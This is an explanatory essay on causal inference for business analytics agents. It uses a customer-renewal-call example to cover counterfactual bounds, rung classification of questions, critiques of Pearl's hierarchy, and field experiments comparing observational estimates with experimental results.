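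Records of people who chose their own treatment can fill part of this gap. Mueller and Pearl (2021), in *Personalized Decision Making*, illustrate this with an invented drug. In a randomised trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, with nearly identical figures for men and women. When patients choose for themselves, 70% of men survive whether they take the drug or not. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't. Together, the two sources show that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none, whereas it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The choices are informative because they reflect traits of patients that, by design, had no influence on who got the drug in the trial. For the same reason, a company that runs an experiment should also keep its records of ordinary decisions.

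The renewal calls raise two such questions. How many of the 2,150 customers who got a call and renewed did the call save? And how many of the 4,830 who got no call and left would a call have kept? For the second question, Tian and Pearl give these bounds, where x and y stand for a call and a renewal, and x′ and y′ for their absence:

max{0, [P(y | do(x)) − P(y)] / P(x′, y′)} ≤ share kept ≤ min{1, [P(y | do(x)) − P(x, y)] / P(x′, y′)}

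The experiment gives P(y | do(x)) = 0.25, and the other figures come from the records. The lower bound is 0, because 0.25 − 0.442 is negative. The upper bound is (0.25 − 0.215) / 0.483, or 7.2%. Counting customers gives the same result. Phoning everyone would produce 2,500 renewals, including 2,150 from customers who already got a call and renewed, so 350 would come from customers who got no call. All 350 could be among the 4,830 who left, which gives the upper bound, or all 350 could have renewed anyway, which gives the lower bound.

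Applying Tian and Pearl's formulas to the example with different kinds of evidence gives these ranges:

| Evidence | Average effect of phoning everyone rather than no one | Renewals saved, of 2,150 | Leavers a call would have kept, of 4,830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of calls and renewals | −30.2 to +69.8 points | 0 to 2,150 | 0 to 4,830 |
| Records of calls and renewals, and an experiment | −15 points | 420 to 1,170 | 0 to 350 |
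| Records of usage, calls and renewals, and a correct graph | −15 points | 641 to 654 | 71 to 184 |
| The full equations | −15 points | 645 | 105 |

Once the company has run an experiment, a call team that wants a bonus could therefore claim at least 420 saved renewals. Usage data make the range much narrower because every heavy user who gets a call renews, which leaves only one way to pair these customers' outcomes with and without a call. An experiment that reported its results by usage group, combined with the same records, would give the same narrow ranges without the graph.

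An analyst can get exact answers by assuming monotonicity, which means that a call never causes anyone to leave. Tian and Pearl show that this assumption, which managers may find plausible, has a testable consequence. If it were true, phoning everyone would produce at least as many renewals as the company gets now. Based on the experiment, phoning everyone would produce 2,500 renewals, and the company now gets 4,420, so the assumption is false. An agent that used it anyway would calculate that calls would have kept −40% of the leavers, which is impossible.

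Many counterfactual assumptions have no such test. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats them as the analyst's choices and proposes keeping them separate from the part of a model that experiments can check. An agent would have to make such a choice to report "2.2%" from the experiment and the records, but not to report "between 0 and 7.2%".

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can sample

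Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, ask which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can measure directly. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions yields a random sample from it. This differs from identifiability, which concerns what someone can compute from other data. Their basic constraint is that a unit can go through each causal mechanism only once. A customer, for example, makes this year's renewal decision once, with or without a call.

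The experiment in which staff write down whom they would phone before a coin toss determines who is phoned meets this constraint, because the staff's choice and the customer's decision each happen once. Recording the choice can lead to better decisions. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a person who wants to limit her time on a social media platform and can log in by phone or desktop. She stays within her limit on 65% of days if she follows her inclination, and on 70% if she uses the device that did better in a plain randomised experiment. If she notes her inclination first and learns which device works best for each inclination, she stays within it on 75%.

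Some experiments can also give different versions of the same fact to different mechanisms. In another of their examples, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and a second to screen them for financial aid. The college can change the name on the CV separately for each model and observe how the same applicant fares when the two names suggest different races. A company could do this wherever two automated systems read the same field, such as a customer's tier.

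An analyst can check whether a question is beyond the reach of such methods by listing its variables and their causes, each with the setting under which it occurs. If the same variable appears under two different settings, no experiment can sample the distribution. The question about customers who left without a call fails this test because it involves the same customer's renewal decision both with and without a call. Bounds are then the best available answer, unless the company can defend a further assumption. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the theory of identification and bounds to cases where realizable counterfactual data are available.

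Passing the test doesn't mean that a particular company can run the experiment, which may require control over systems it does not own. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) therefore makes the available experimental capabilities an explicit part of the problem. An agent's specification could likewise list what the agent, or the staff it works with, can randomise.

### When an agent's own action counts as an experiment

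An agent that only runs queries never intervenes in the business, but some agents can also act, for instance by calling another program or writing to a database. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) gives a condition, called intervention independence, under which the results of such actions count as evidence about do(X = x). The agent's control signal must determine the value of X, independently of whatever normally influences X. The outcomes that follow the action then have the distribution P(Y | do(X = x)) without adjustment. The condition fails if the process under study also carries out the intervention. Chang and Geng's example is rephrasing a prompt to the same language model.

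A designer should apply the condition more strictly than its wording requires, because it mentions only the usual causes of the action. For example, an agent that takes over the call list might pick customers by contract size, which staff had always ignored. Its choices may be independent of everything that used to determine the calls, but if customers with large contracts renew more often, its results are confounded again. The agent's choice must also be independent of the other causes of the outcome, and a random draw is the surest way to achieve that.

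If an agent chooses customers by a rule and logs every input to that rule, the company can adjust for those inputs when it estimates the action's effect, because they block the back-door paths into the agent's decisions. However, a fixed rule treats all customers with the same inputs the same way, which leaves no overlap between treated and untreated customers, so the agent would need to make some random exceptions.

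The effect of an action also depends on which variable the agent sets. Writing "phone this customer" in a field that the dialling system reads causes a call, but writing "phoned" in the call log changes only the log.

### Where the graph comes from

All of the results on adjustment start from a graph, which, according to Shpitser and Pearl, comes either from a human expert or from experiments. Algorithms that learn graphs from observational data typically return a class of graphs, because different graphs can fit the same records. Park and Lee study which actions are still worth trying when an agent knows only this class.

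The assumptions in a graph lie mostly in its missing arrows, and data can test some of these assumptions. Suppose staff say they choose which customers to call based on usage and ignore region. If that is true, and region and calls have no hidden common cause, customers with the same usage should be equally likely to get a call in every region. An agent could check this with a query.

The most important assumption about the renewal calls is that nothing unrecorded influences both the decision to phone and the renewal. The records can't test this assumption, because the graph of usage, calls and renewals connects every pair of variables and so implies no independence that the records could contradict. An experiment can expose a mistake, since the adjusted rates should match the experimental ones if the assumption holds. Tian and Pearl similarly say that the assumption of no confounding can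 be tested only by comparing experimental with observational data. Without an experiment, a company has to rely on what its staff know about how they chose whom to phone.

An adjusted estimate needs a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far the answer would move if the assumption behind the adjustment were somewhat wrong. Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, recommends starting with weak assumptions and wide bounds, then observing how the bounds tighten as the assumptions get stronger. He cites the economist Charles Manski, who described a trade-off between how informative a conclusion is and how credible it is.

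In a simple version for the renewal calls, suppose that among customers with the same usage, those who got a call and those who didn't would have renewal rates at most d points apart if staff treated both groups alike. Each customer has one missing outcome, which the adjustment fills in from the other group with an average error of at most d, so the estimated effect of −15 points is off by at most d. Phoning everyone could be better than phoning no one only if d were more than 15, which could happen if staff tended to phone people who had sounded unhappy.

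The people who make the calls would have to judge whether a gap of 15 points is plausible. For scale, if the company ignored usage, the gap between the two groups would be 28 points without a call and 69 points with one. An agent that reports the −15 should also state the assumption behind it and how large a gap would reverse the conclusion, so that a manager who knows how staff pick customers can object.

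## Sorting explanatory questions by rung

The methods in the previous section start from a formal query such as P(renewal | do(call)), but managers ask questions in ordinary language. Before an agent can check whether the records are sufficient to answer a question, it has to work out which quantity the manager wants. Finding the question's rung seems a natural first step, and the question word may suggest which rung it is.

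### What, how and why

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews research by philosophers and psychologists on how people explain things to each other. Drawing on *The Book of Why*, he proposes a simple model with three classes of explanatory question:

| Question | Reasoning | What the reasoner does |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Associative | Infers from the observed events which unobserved events could have occurred |
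| How? | Interventionist | Simulates a change in the situation to see if the event still happens |
| Why? | Counterfactual | Simulates alternative causes to see if the event still happens |

Miller groups "what if" questions with "how" questions. He considers "why" questions the hardest because they require mentally undoing something that happened, as well as the other two kinds of reasoning.

Business questions don't follow this scheme closely. "What drove the fall in renewals?" is about a cause, and "How did renewals do in April?" is about a figure. "Why" can mean several things. Suppose the company raised its price in March, renewals fell in April, and a manager asks why. She may only want the pattern, in which case it might be enough to run a query, which could show that nearly all of the fall came from small accounts. She may want to know what the company could change to bring renewals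 back, which is an intervention question. Or she may want to know whether the price rise caused the fall, which depends on what would have happened in April at the old price.

An action that would reverse the fall need not address its cause. If a rival's new product drew customers away, a discount might win them back even though the lack of one did not cause the fall. An agent that answers one of these questions when the manager meant another can give a correct answer and still lead her to a bad decision.

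In his review, Miller argues that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, which he calls the "foil", so identifying the foil narrows the question. For April's renewals, the foil could be last April, the forecast, or a region where renewals held steady. Comparing with last April brings in everything that changed over the year, while comparing with the other region leaves out whatever affected both. Miller also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes "how come?" from "what for?". "Why did we phone fewer customers in May?" may be a "what for?" question about somebody's reason, which the agent would probably find only in a memo, if it was recorded at all.

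### Sorting quantities instead of questions

Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, classify estimands rather than the wording of questions. An estimand is the exact quantity needed to answer a question, with its population, comparison, outcome and period fixed. In their notation, Y(1) is what a customer would do with a call and Y(0) is what she would do without one, and nobody can observe both for the same customer.

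Their rule has two parts:

- An estimand is on rung 2 if it depends only on the separate distributions of Y(1) and Y(0). These can be distributions for everyone or for a group, such as the customers who got a call.
- It is on rung 3 if it depends on how Y(1) and Y(0) pair up within customers (their joint distribution), if it combines outcomes from incompatible interventions, or if it concerns one individual's outcome.

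Wu and Wang leave out rung 1, so their rule doesn't help an agent recognise a manager who only wants a pattern.

The average effect of phoning everyone rather than no one is the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0). In the renewal-call model, that is 25% − 40% = −15 percentage points. An experiment can measure each rate in a different group of customers, so the average effect is on rung 2.

The share harmed is the proportion of customers who would renew without a call but leave after one, so it depends on how each customer's two outcomes are paired. In the model, calls would drive away 22.5% of customers (30% of the 7,500 who are not committed) and win over 7.5%, and the difference between these shares is the average effect. The experiment alone is compatible with any share harmed from 15% to 40%. It would be 15% if everyone who renews with a call would also renew without one, and 40% if no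 customer would renew both with and without a call.

Wu and Wang give a medical example in which this gap could affect a decision. In each of two groups of patients, 40% would survive without treatment and 60% with it. The treatment saves 20% of the first group and kills no one, while in the second group it saves 50% and kills 30%. A trial would show the same 20-point benefit for both groups.

Some assumptions narrow the range. For example, Wu and Wang say it is often reasonable to assume that the two outcomes are positively associated, which here means that customers who would renew with a call are more likely than others to renew without one. This would lower the upper limit on the share harmed from 40% to 30%. But the experiment can't test the assumption, so an agent that uses it should report it alongside the range.

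Did the call drive away a customer who got one and left? One version of this question is what share of such customers would have renewed without the call. In the model, 750 customers got a call and left, and 225 of them, or 30%, would have renewed without it. This share is on rung 3 because it depends on each customer's outcome both with a call and without one.

The other version is about her alone. Wu and Wang hold that this is a well-defined target only if we assume that what each person would do under each action is a fixed fact. Even then, Pearl's method for answering it requires the equations and the values of her background factors. In the model, her leaving after a call shows that she was not committed, but not whether she was one of the 30% of such customers who would have renewed if left alone.

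| Estimand | Rung under Wu and Wang's rule | Value in the model | Range from an experiment and records of calls and renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of phoning everyone rather than no one | 2 | −15 points | −15 points |
| Share of all customers whom a call would drive away | 3 | 22.5% | 19.2% to 30.2% |
| Share of those who got a call and left who would have renewed without it | 3 | 30% | 0% to 100% |
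| Whether one particular customer who got a call and left would have renewed without it | 3 | Yes or no, with a 30% chance of yes | Either |

The second and third estimands are both on rung 3, and the company has the same evidence for both, but it can say something useful about the second and nothing about the third. A requirement that treated all rung 3 questions alike would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

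### When the rung depends on the convention

The average effect on the treated is the average effect among the people who got the treatment. For the 2,900 customers who got a call, it is 14.4 percentage points, the difference between the 74.1% who renewed and the 59.7% who would have renewed without the call.

The 59.7% combines an intervention (no call) with an observation that contradicts it (these customers did get one), which can put the estimand on rung 3 under Pearl's convention. Wu and Wang put it on rung 2 because it compares two separate rates within one group and doesn't require knowing how the outcomes pair up. They add that people can use different conventions and still agree on whether data can identify the effect. Here, an ordinary experiment and the company's records are enough to identify it. If the company phoned no one, 4,000 customers would renew. Of these, 2,270 are among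 the customers who got no call, so the other 1,730 must be among the 2,900 who did, which gives 59.7%.

This matters for analytics agents because one of the most natural readings of "why did renewals fall?" has the same form. To find out how much the price rise contributed, we compare the renewal rate of customers who faced the new price with the rate they would have had at the old one. Pearl's convention lets us place this question on rung 3, where he also puts "Why?", while Wu and Wang's convention places it on rung 2.

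If a specification tells an agent to abstain from rung 3 questions, one engineer might build an agent that refuses to estimate the effect of the price rise and another might build one that estimates it, and both could claim to have met the requirement. A safer requirement would name the estimand and the evidence the agent must have, as a later section does in a worked example. If the requirement also cites a rung, it should say which convention it follows.

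Questions about how an effect came about raise a similar problem. Suppose calls work partly through the conversation and partly through a discount code that some customers receive afterwards, and a manager asks how much the conversation achieves by itself. The agent could compare phoning everyone with phoning no one while withholding the code from all customers. This "controlled direct effect" is on rung 2. Or it could ask what would happen if the company phoned everyone but each customer got the code only if she would have got it without a call. This "natural direct effect" is on rung 3 because it combines two incompatible situations, one where the customer is called and one where she isn't. Wu and Wang warn against treating the controlled effect as a general substitute for the natural one, because the two measure different things.

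The word "counterfactual" can mislead readers of a specification. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) point out in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* that, in research on explaining AI systems, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would change a model's prediction. For example, a model that flags customers who are likely to leave might not have flagged one customer if she had logged in three more times. This is a fact about the model, and prompting her to log in might not make her more likely to stay.

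### What people ask

A designer could reasonably give causal questions little attention if staff rarely asked them. Estimates of how common these questions are vary enormously, mainly because researchers define them differently.

Ceraolo, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024) collected 13,500 questions in English for *CausalQuest*, a third each from the forum Quora, the search engines Google and Bing, and conversations with chatbots. Two of the researchers separately labelled 500 questions as causal or not, with moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They settled their differences by discussion, checked that GPT-4 matched the agreed labels 89% of the time, and then used it to label the full set. GPT-4 labelled 42% of the questions as causal. The share was 59% for Quora, 46% for chatbots and 22% for search engines.

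The definition was very broad. The instructions to GPT-4 counted requests for a restaurant recommendation or a vegan recipe, because the person wants something that will cause a good meal. They also counted many coding tasks and questions about who invented something. Ceraolo and colleagues then sorted the causal questions by what the person was after:

| Type | Share of causal questions | Example |
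|---|---|---|
| Causes | 36.3% | Why did the Roman Empire fall? |
| Steps | 27.8% | How do I start a tech channel on YouTube? |
| Recommendations | 12.2% | What are the best ways to improve my writing skills? |
| Algorithms | 11.4% | How to prepare a Chettinad chicken gravy? |
| Effects | 8.5% | What would happen if Middleware is removed? |
| Whether one thing causes another | 3.8% | Is drinking packed juice safe and hygienic? |

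Requests for steps, recommendations or algorithms make up about half of the causal questions. If they are not counted as causal, the causal share of the whole collection falls from 42% to about 21%.

In these data, 635 of the 647 questions with "why" were causal, so the word is a good sign of a causal question. But those 635 are only 11% of all the causal questions, and at most 23% of the narrower set about causes, effects and causal relations, so an agent that relied on "why" would miss most questions in either set.

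*CausalQA* (Bondarenko, Wolska and colleagues, 2022) used a much narrower definition, which excludes "how to" questions. Of about 1.5 billion question-like queries that people sent to the Russian search engine Yandex in 2012, about 5% matched at least one of seven rules based on phrases such as "why" or "what happens if". This is probably an underestimate, since the English rules caught only 80% of the causal questions in a hand-labelled sample. People can also find the category hard to apply, as the two annotators of that sample reached a kappa of only 0.54.

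Both teams also studied the same two collections of Google and Bing queries. Bondarenko and colleagues used rules that classified 0.4% of the Google questions and 2.5% of the Bing questions as causal, excluding those without a recorded answer. Ceraolo and colleagues drew equal samples from the two collections and classified 22% of the questions as causal. A designer who quotes either team's figures without its definition of a causal question could make such questions look negligible or very common.

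Neither team reports how many questions fall on each rung, and the two attempts to match question types to rungs are inconsistent. Ceraolo and colleagues put "What makes a successful actor?" on rung 1, although they describe it as a search for the causes of an effect. Miller classifies the search for causes whose removal would prevent an event as interventionist reasoning, which corresponds to rung 2.

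Bondarenko and colleagues distinguish a question's wording from what the person wants. They class "Why can't I log in into Facebook?" as a request for a solution, although it is worded as a question about a cause. The person asking would be happy with a working password reset, even without an explanation. A similar question about VKontakte, a Russian social network, was a frequent "why" query on Yandex. A manager who asks why renewals fell may likewise want to know what to do next.

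She may also already suspect a cause. *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks* (2026) compares "why" questions on Reddit with the causal beliefs in earlier posts, and finds that the questions arise from those beliefs. If managers' questions arise the same way, an agent could save time by asking which cause the manager already suspects, though it should also look for others.

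All of this is weak evidence about business use. Ceraolo and colleagues assign 18.8% of their causal questions to society, economy and business, but their example is about starting a side hustle with ChatGPT. They also point out that people tend to ask a tool only questions they expect it to answer well. The query log of an agent that is good only at totals will therefore contain fewer causal questions than staff have. A company would learn more about what its staff need by classifying their questions, including those they send to human analysts.

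### Objections to the rungs

Philip Dawid set out his scepticism about rung 3 in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), where he objected to conclusions that depend on assumptions no data could test. Wu and Wang contrast his view, in which a customer's response to a call is random, with the assumption that each customer's response is already fixed before the call. If Dawid is right, there may be no fact about whether the customer who left would have stayed.

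Wu and Wang accept that the assumptions behind rung 3 answers can't be tested with the observed data. They recommend reporting ranges in many cases, and they consider average effects the right target for decisions about whole populations. A company deciding whether to phone everyone can therefore avoid the dispute. The dispute is harder to avoid when setting the call team's bonus, because the team is asking for credit for particular renewals. The company could still pay for the average effect on the customers who got a call, which is 14.4 points, or about 420 renewals. That figure is the renewals saved by the calls minus those lost because of them, and the company can calculate it without knowing which customers the calls saved.

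The philosopher Tim Maudlin praised *The Book of Why* in a 2019 review for Boston Review but, according to Wikipedia's article on the book, criticised it for giving counterfactuals a separate rung. There is an obvious case for this criticism, because saying that a call will make a customer renew already implies something about what she would do without it. Pearl responded in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), a blog post that counts the difference between rungs 2 and 3 among the book's "not-so-obvious points".

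Under Wu and Wang's rule, each side seems partly right. They write the estimands on both rungs in terms of what would happen under each action, so the language does not distinguish the rungs. The rungs differ in the evidence they need, because an experiment reveals the distribution of outcomes under each action but not how those outcomes are paired. This difference in evidence is what matters to a designer, who has to decide what data an agent needs.

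The statistician Andrew Gelman raises a more practical objection. He doubts that the do-operator makes sense for every variable. In a comment under his review, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (Gelman, 2019), he accepts it for a drug trial, where someone either gives the drug or doesn't. But there are many ways to lower a person's weight, some healthier than others, so the effect of do(weight = 70 kg) on health is unclear.

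Many business metrics, like body weight, can be changed in several ways that have different effects. A manager may ask what would happen to renewals if usage rose by 10%. The company could train customers, send reminders, or redesign a page so that every task takes more clicks. All three might raise recorded usage, but the third would probably lose customers.

In reply, one reader of Gelman's blog suggested adding diet and exercise to the causal graph and intervening on those instead. Another defended the idealised question, arguing that physicists agree about what the Earth would do if the Sun's mass vanished, even though nobody can make that happen. This reader added that a realistic instruction to lose weight is a mixture of specific interventions, each with some probability. The first reply is more useful for an agent, because a company can't act on "usage" directly. When a manager asks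 about a metric that nobody can set, the agent should ask which action she has in mind.

Aronow and Sävje (2020) object more to the tone of *The Book of Why*. They worry that it will make newcomers, especially policy-makers, too optimistic about causal models. A company could make the same mistake by labeling each question with a rung and assuming it has dealt with causality. Labeling a question takes a few seconds, but finding a defensible causal graph may take weeks of talking to the people who chose which customers to phone.

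### The cause of a single event

Another complaint is that even a correct rung 3 probability can miss what people mean by "the cause". Suppose a customer's card expires in the morning and the system closes her account. With a valid card, she would have cancelled that evening as she had planned. The probability that the expired card made a difference to whether she left that day is therefore zero, even though it ended her subscription.

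Philosophers call this the problem of actual causation. Miller summarises a definition by Joseph Halpern and Pearl, which also uses structural causal models. Informally, it has three conditions: the cause and the event both happened, the event would not have happened if the cause had been different, and the cause includes nothing irrelevant. The full definition lets us test the second condition while holding some other facts as they actually were. The customer never cancelled, because her account was already closed. If we hold fixed that she never cancelled and give her a valid card, she stays, so the expired card counts as the cause.

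Someone recording why each account closed needs to know that the card expired, but someone deciding whether to pay for a system that updates expired cards needs to know that it wouldn't have kept this customer. To identify the expired card as the cause, an agent needs a model of the sequence of events in her case, which renewal rates don't provide.

An outcome can also have more than one necessary cause. Suppose a group of customers left because a price rise and an outage came in the same month, and neither alone would have driven them away. Undoing either would have kept all of them, so each was necessary for 100% of the departures. These figures total 200%, so an agent would be wrong to present them as shares of the blame.

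Miller reports that people rarely want a complete list of causes. They pick one or two, based partly on whether a cause was unusual or within someone's control. Pearl's hierarchy has no rule for making that choice. If the manager wants a single cause, the agent has to know whether she is seeking compensation from the hosting company or deciding whether to reverse the price rise.

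## Field experiments that checked observational answers

If a company estimates an action's effect from its records and then runs a randomised experiment on the same question, the difference between the two results measures the error in the first estimate.

The economist Robert LaLonde made this kind of comparison in 1986, using a job-training programme for people with very poor employment prospects. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, recount his study and reanalyse the data. The programme had admitted people at random, and the experiment showed that training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, as an evaluator without an experiment might have done. His seven regressions adjusted for various combinations of age, education, race, marital status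 and earlier earnings. Many of the estimates were large and negative, which would mean that training had reduced earnings. The men in the experiment had earned an average of $3,000 in 1975, while the average was $14,000 for men in one survey and $19,000 in the other.

Poor comparison groups and the small number of variables could explain the errors in the observational answers. Online companies have much better data, and advertising experiments show how much that data helps.

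### Advertising at eBay and Facebook

A company that pays for search ads can see who clicked on one and then bought something. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large field experiments at eBay that tested how many of these sales the ads caused. The returns were a fraction of the non-experimental estimates, and ads on searches for eBay's own brand had no measurable short-term benefit. The intention to buy is the confounder, since someone who searches for "eBay" is probably going to the site already, whether or not she clicks on the ad. On other searches, the ads won over new and infrequent users. However, most of the spending went on frequent users, whose purchases the ads did not affect, so the average return was negative.

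Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, made similar comparisons for 15 advertising experiments at Facebook. The matching and regression methods they tried tended to overestimate the ads' effects. In half of the studies, every method's estimate of the percentage increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

In their much larger follow-up, *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 experiments from 2019 and 2020, with 7.9 billion observations, each of one user in one experiment. In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. When the advertiser's ad won the auction to be shown to a control user, Facebook showed the runner-up instead. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad at least once.

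For the observational estimate, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't. An advertiser running an ordinary campaign, with no control group, would have to make the same comparison. The observational and experimental estimates have the same estimand, the average effect on people who saw the ad, so a difference between them is not due to measuring different effects.

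The adjustment used more than 5,000 features of each user. These included age, interests, activity on Facebook, up to a month of earlier actions on the advertiser's site, and Facebook's own prediction of how likely the user was to respond. Gordon and colleagues tried two forms of back-door adjustment, both using deep neural networks:

- **Propensity score matching** predicts each user's chance of seeing the ad and compares users whose chances are similar.
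- **Double machine learning** predicts both who sees the ad and who takes the action the advertiser wants, and combines the two predictions in a way that limits the bias from errors in either.

The table gives the results as "lift", the number of extra actions the ad caused as a percentage of the number the same people would have taken without it.

| Action | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching | Median error of double machine learning |
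|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

An advertiser might well pay for a campaign that raised purchases by 24% but cancel one that raised them by 5%. Estimates from double machine learning differed from the experimental results by a statistically significant amount for 75% of the 1,673 outcomes in these experiments, and estimates from matching did for 89%.

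Adjustment did bring both methods closer to the truth than a simple comparison of viewers and non-viewers about four times out of five, and double machine learning removed at least half of the bias in more than half of the cases. But the remaining errors went both ways, so an advertiser couldn't correct them by dividing every estimate by a constant. In one group of campaigns, the experiments found a median lift of 56% in middle steps such as adding an item to a cart. A quarter of the double machine learning estimates for this group were about −100% or lower, and a lift of −100% would mean that the ad had put off everyone who would otherwise have taken that step.

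### Why 5,000 variables were not enough

Gordon and colleagues consider this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad, and its predictions about that person change continually. To correct for the selection, an analyst would need to know what determined whether the ad entered each auction, whether it won, and whether it appeared on the screen. Facebook typically doesn't keep all this information, since it probably runs billions of auctions a day, each involving hundreds of pieces of data.

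The 5,000 features recorded most of a user's characteristics as of the Sunday before the campaign, and Facebook's prediction as of the first auction in which it considered her. Suppose two users look identical on Sunday, and on Wednesday one starts shopping for a sofa. Facebook's system may respond by showing her more sofa ads, and she is also more likely to buy a sofa with or without them. Her new interest is a confounder, and none of the Sunday features records it. Time spent online has a similar effect, because people who often visit Facebook see more ads and also tend to do more on other sites.

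The same thing could easily happen with the renewal calls. If the database stores usage once a month but staff look at that morning's figures when they decide whom to phone, adjusting for the monthly figure leaves part of the back-door path open, and adjusting for hundreds of other columns might not close it. A designer should therefore ask whether the database records what the decision-maker knew at the time, and worry less about how many columns it has.

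Small effects are also harder to estimate. When ads raise purchases by only 5%, even a modest difference between viewers and non-viewers that remains after adjustment can be larger than the effect. The adjusted estimates had smaller percentage errors when few people would have acted without the ad, when the campaign sought new customers rather than past visitors, and when a larger share of the test group never saw the ad. Errors were still high in these campaigns.

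User choice, like complex ad auctions, can make observational estimates unreliable. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* reports four comparisons on Twitter in which users chose whether to receive the treatment. Matching, regression and weighting were again poor substitutes for the experiments. Companies face this problem whenever they compare customers who adopted a new feature with those who didn't.

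### Prices in a supermarket chain

An agent asked about the effect of raising a price could draw on shops' records of many past price changes. *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) tested such records against an experiment at a grocery chain in the American Midwest. For 35 weeks, a pricing company set random prices for 409 products in 82 shops, while 34 other shops priced the same products as usual.

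The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in units sold when the price rises by 1%. The average elasticity estimated from the experimental prices was −0.34, while the estimate from ordinary prices was about −2.0. These estimates lead to opposite pricing decisions. At −0.34, a 10% price rise would cut units sold by about 3% and raise revenue by about 6%, but at −2.0 it would cut units sold by about 20% and revenue by about 12%.

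Differences between the two sets of shops don't explain the gap. The 82 shops had an average elasticity of −2.05 before the experiment, and it changed to −0.34 only when their prices were randomized. Bray and colleagues suspect that the estimates from ordinary prices are still confounded. For example, managers may discount a product in the season when shoppers are most responsive to its price, which makes discounts look more effective than they would be at other times. The researchers tried controlling for promotions, studying the days around each price change, and using several instruments, including wholesale prices and the chain's prices elsewhere. None of these methods closed the gap.

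In this case, though, the experiment is open to question. The Unjournal's *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* contains two 2026 evaluations of a revised version of the study, whose title changed from "cannot" to "does not". One evaluator, Lars Roemheld, calculates that with an elasticity of −0.34, a grocer could raise its prices by 20% and increase its net profit margin from 2–3% to as much as 13–15%. It would be strange for a whole industry to overlook such a gain. He asks whether staff posted all the experimental prices, whether cheap products sold out, and whether shoppers noticed the changes.

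Roemheld also points out that 93% of the ordinary price changes were temporary reductions. A sale with a sign on the shelf and an unannounced price cut are different actions and could plausibly have different effects. This is the same difficulty Gelman raised about setting a person's weight. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap remained when Bray and colleagues left out temporary reductions.

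The other evaluator, who is anonymous, suggests that elasticity may vary with price, so that a model with a single elasticity produces different results for different price ranges. However, Bray and colleagues report in a later abstract that separating the estimates by price and by size of change doesn't reconcile them either. There is strong evidence for a large gap, but weaker evidence that −0.34 is the right figure for a chain-wide price rise.

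### Where adjustment worked

Bray and colleagues cite one clear success for observational methods, a study of whether people on Facebook share a link because their friends did. Friends have similar tastes and would share many of the same links anyway, so a simple comparison overstated their influence by more than 300%. Adjusting for demographic variables barely reduced this bias, but adjusting for how often people had done closely related things in the past removed 91% of it. With a larger set of variables, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental result.

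Adjustment may not work for every question about social influence. In *Estimating Peer Effects in Networks with Peer Encouragement Designs*, Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016) studied how feedback from others affects what people do on a social network. They found that observational estimates were too high for some effects and too low for others.

LaLonde's data also produced an apparent success. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba took the men whose 1974 earnings were also known and compared them with similar men in the surveys. Their estimates came close to $1,794, the experimental figure for this subset. Imbens and Xu later analyzed the same subset using a simple comparison of averages and nine methods of adjustment, including several based on machine learning. With one of the two surveys, the simple comparison gave an effect of −$8,497, but all nine methods gave positive estimates,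 several of them close to $1,794. When Imbens and Xu removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates agreed more closely and were around $1,911, the experimental figure for the remaining men.

With the other survey, removing such people also brought the methods closer together, but every estimate was negative, while the experimental figure was $306. The samples were too small for this difference to be statistically significant. Even so, an agent should not present agreement among several estimators as evidence that the answer is right, because estimators that adjust for the same columns can all be biased by the same omitted confounder.

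A placebo test gives a better warning. It applies the same adjustment to an outcome the action cannot have affected, so the correct answer is zero. Imbens and Xu used earnings in 1975, before the training began. With either survey, every method produced a substantial negative estimate of the training's effect on these earnings. An evaluator without an experiment would have good reason to distrust both surveys, including the one that happened to give the right answer.

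An agent could run a test like this on the renewal calls. If staff choose customers only by usage and chance, then among customers with the same usage, those who got a call this year should have spent about as much last year as those who didn't. A clear difference would suggest that staff also consider something else. Passing the test would not prove that adjusting for usage is enough, because a confounder may have arisen only recently, as the sofa buyer's interest did on Wednesday.

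Imbens and Xu give an example that passes easily, a survey of lottery players in Massachusetts that measured how prize size affects later earnings. The data include each player's earnings in the six years before the win, so they contain a good history of the behaviour in question, as in the study of shared links. The Facebook advertising data included only up to a month of such history, and the ad system kept responding to newer information.

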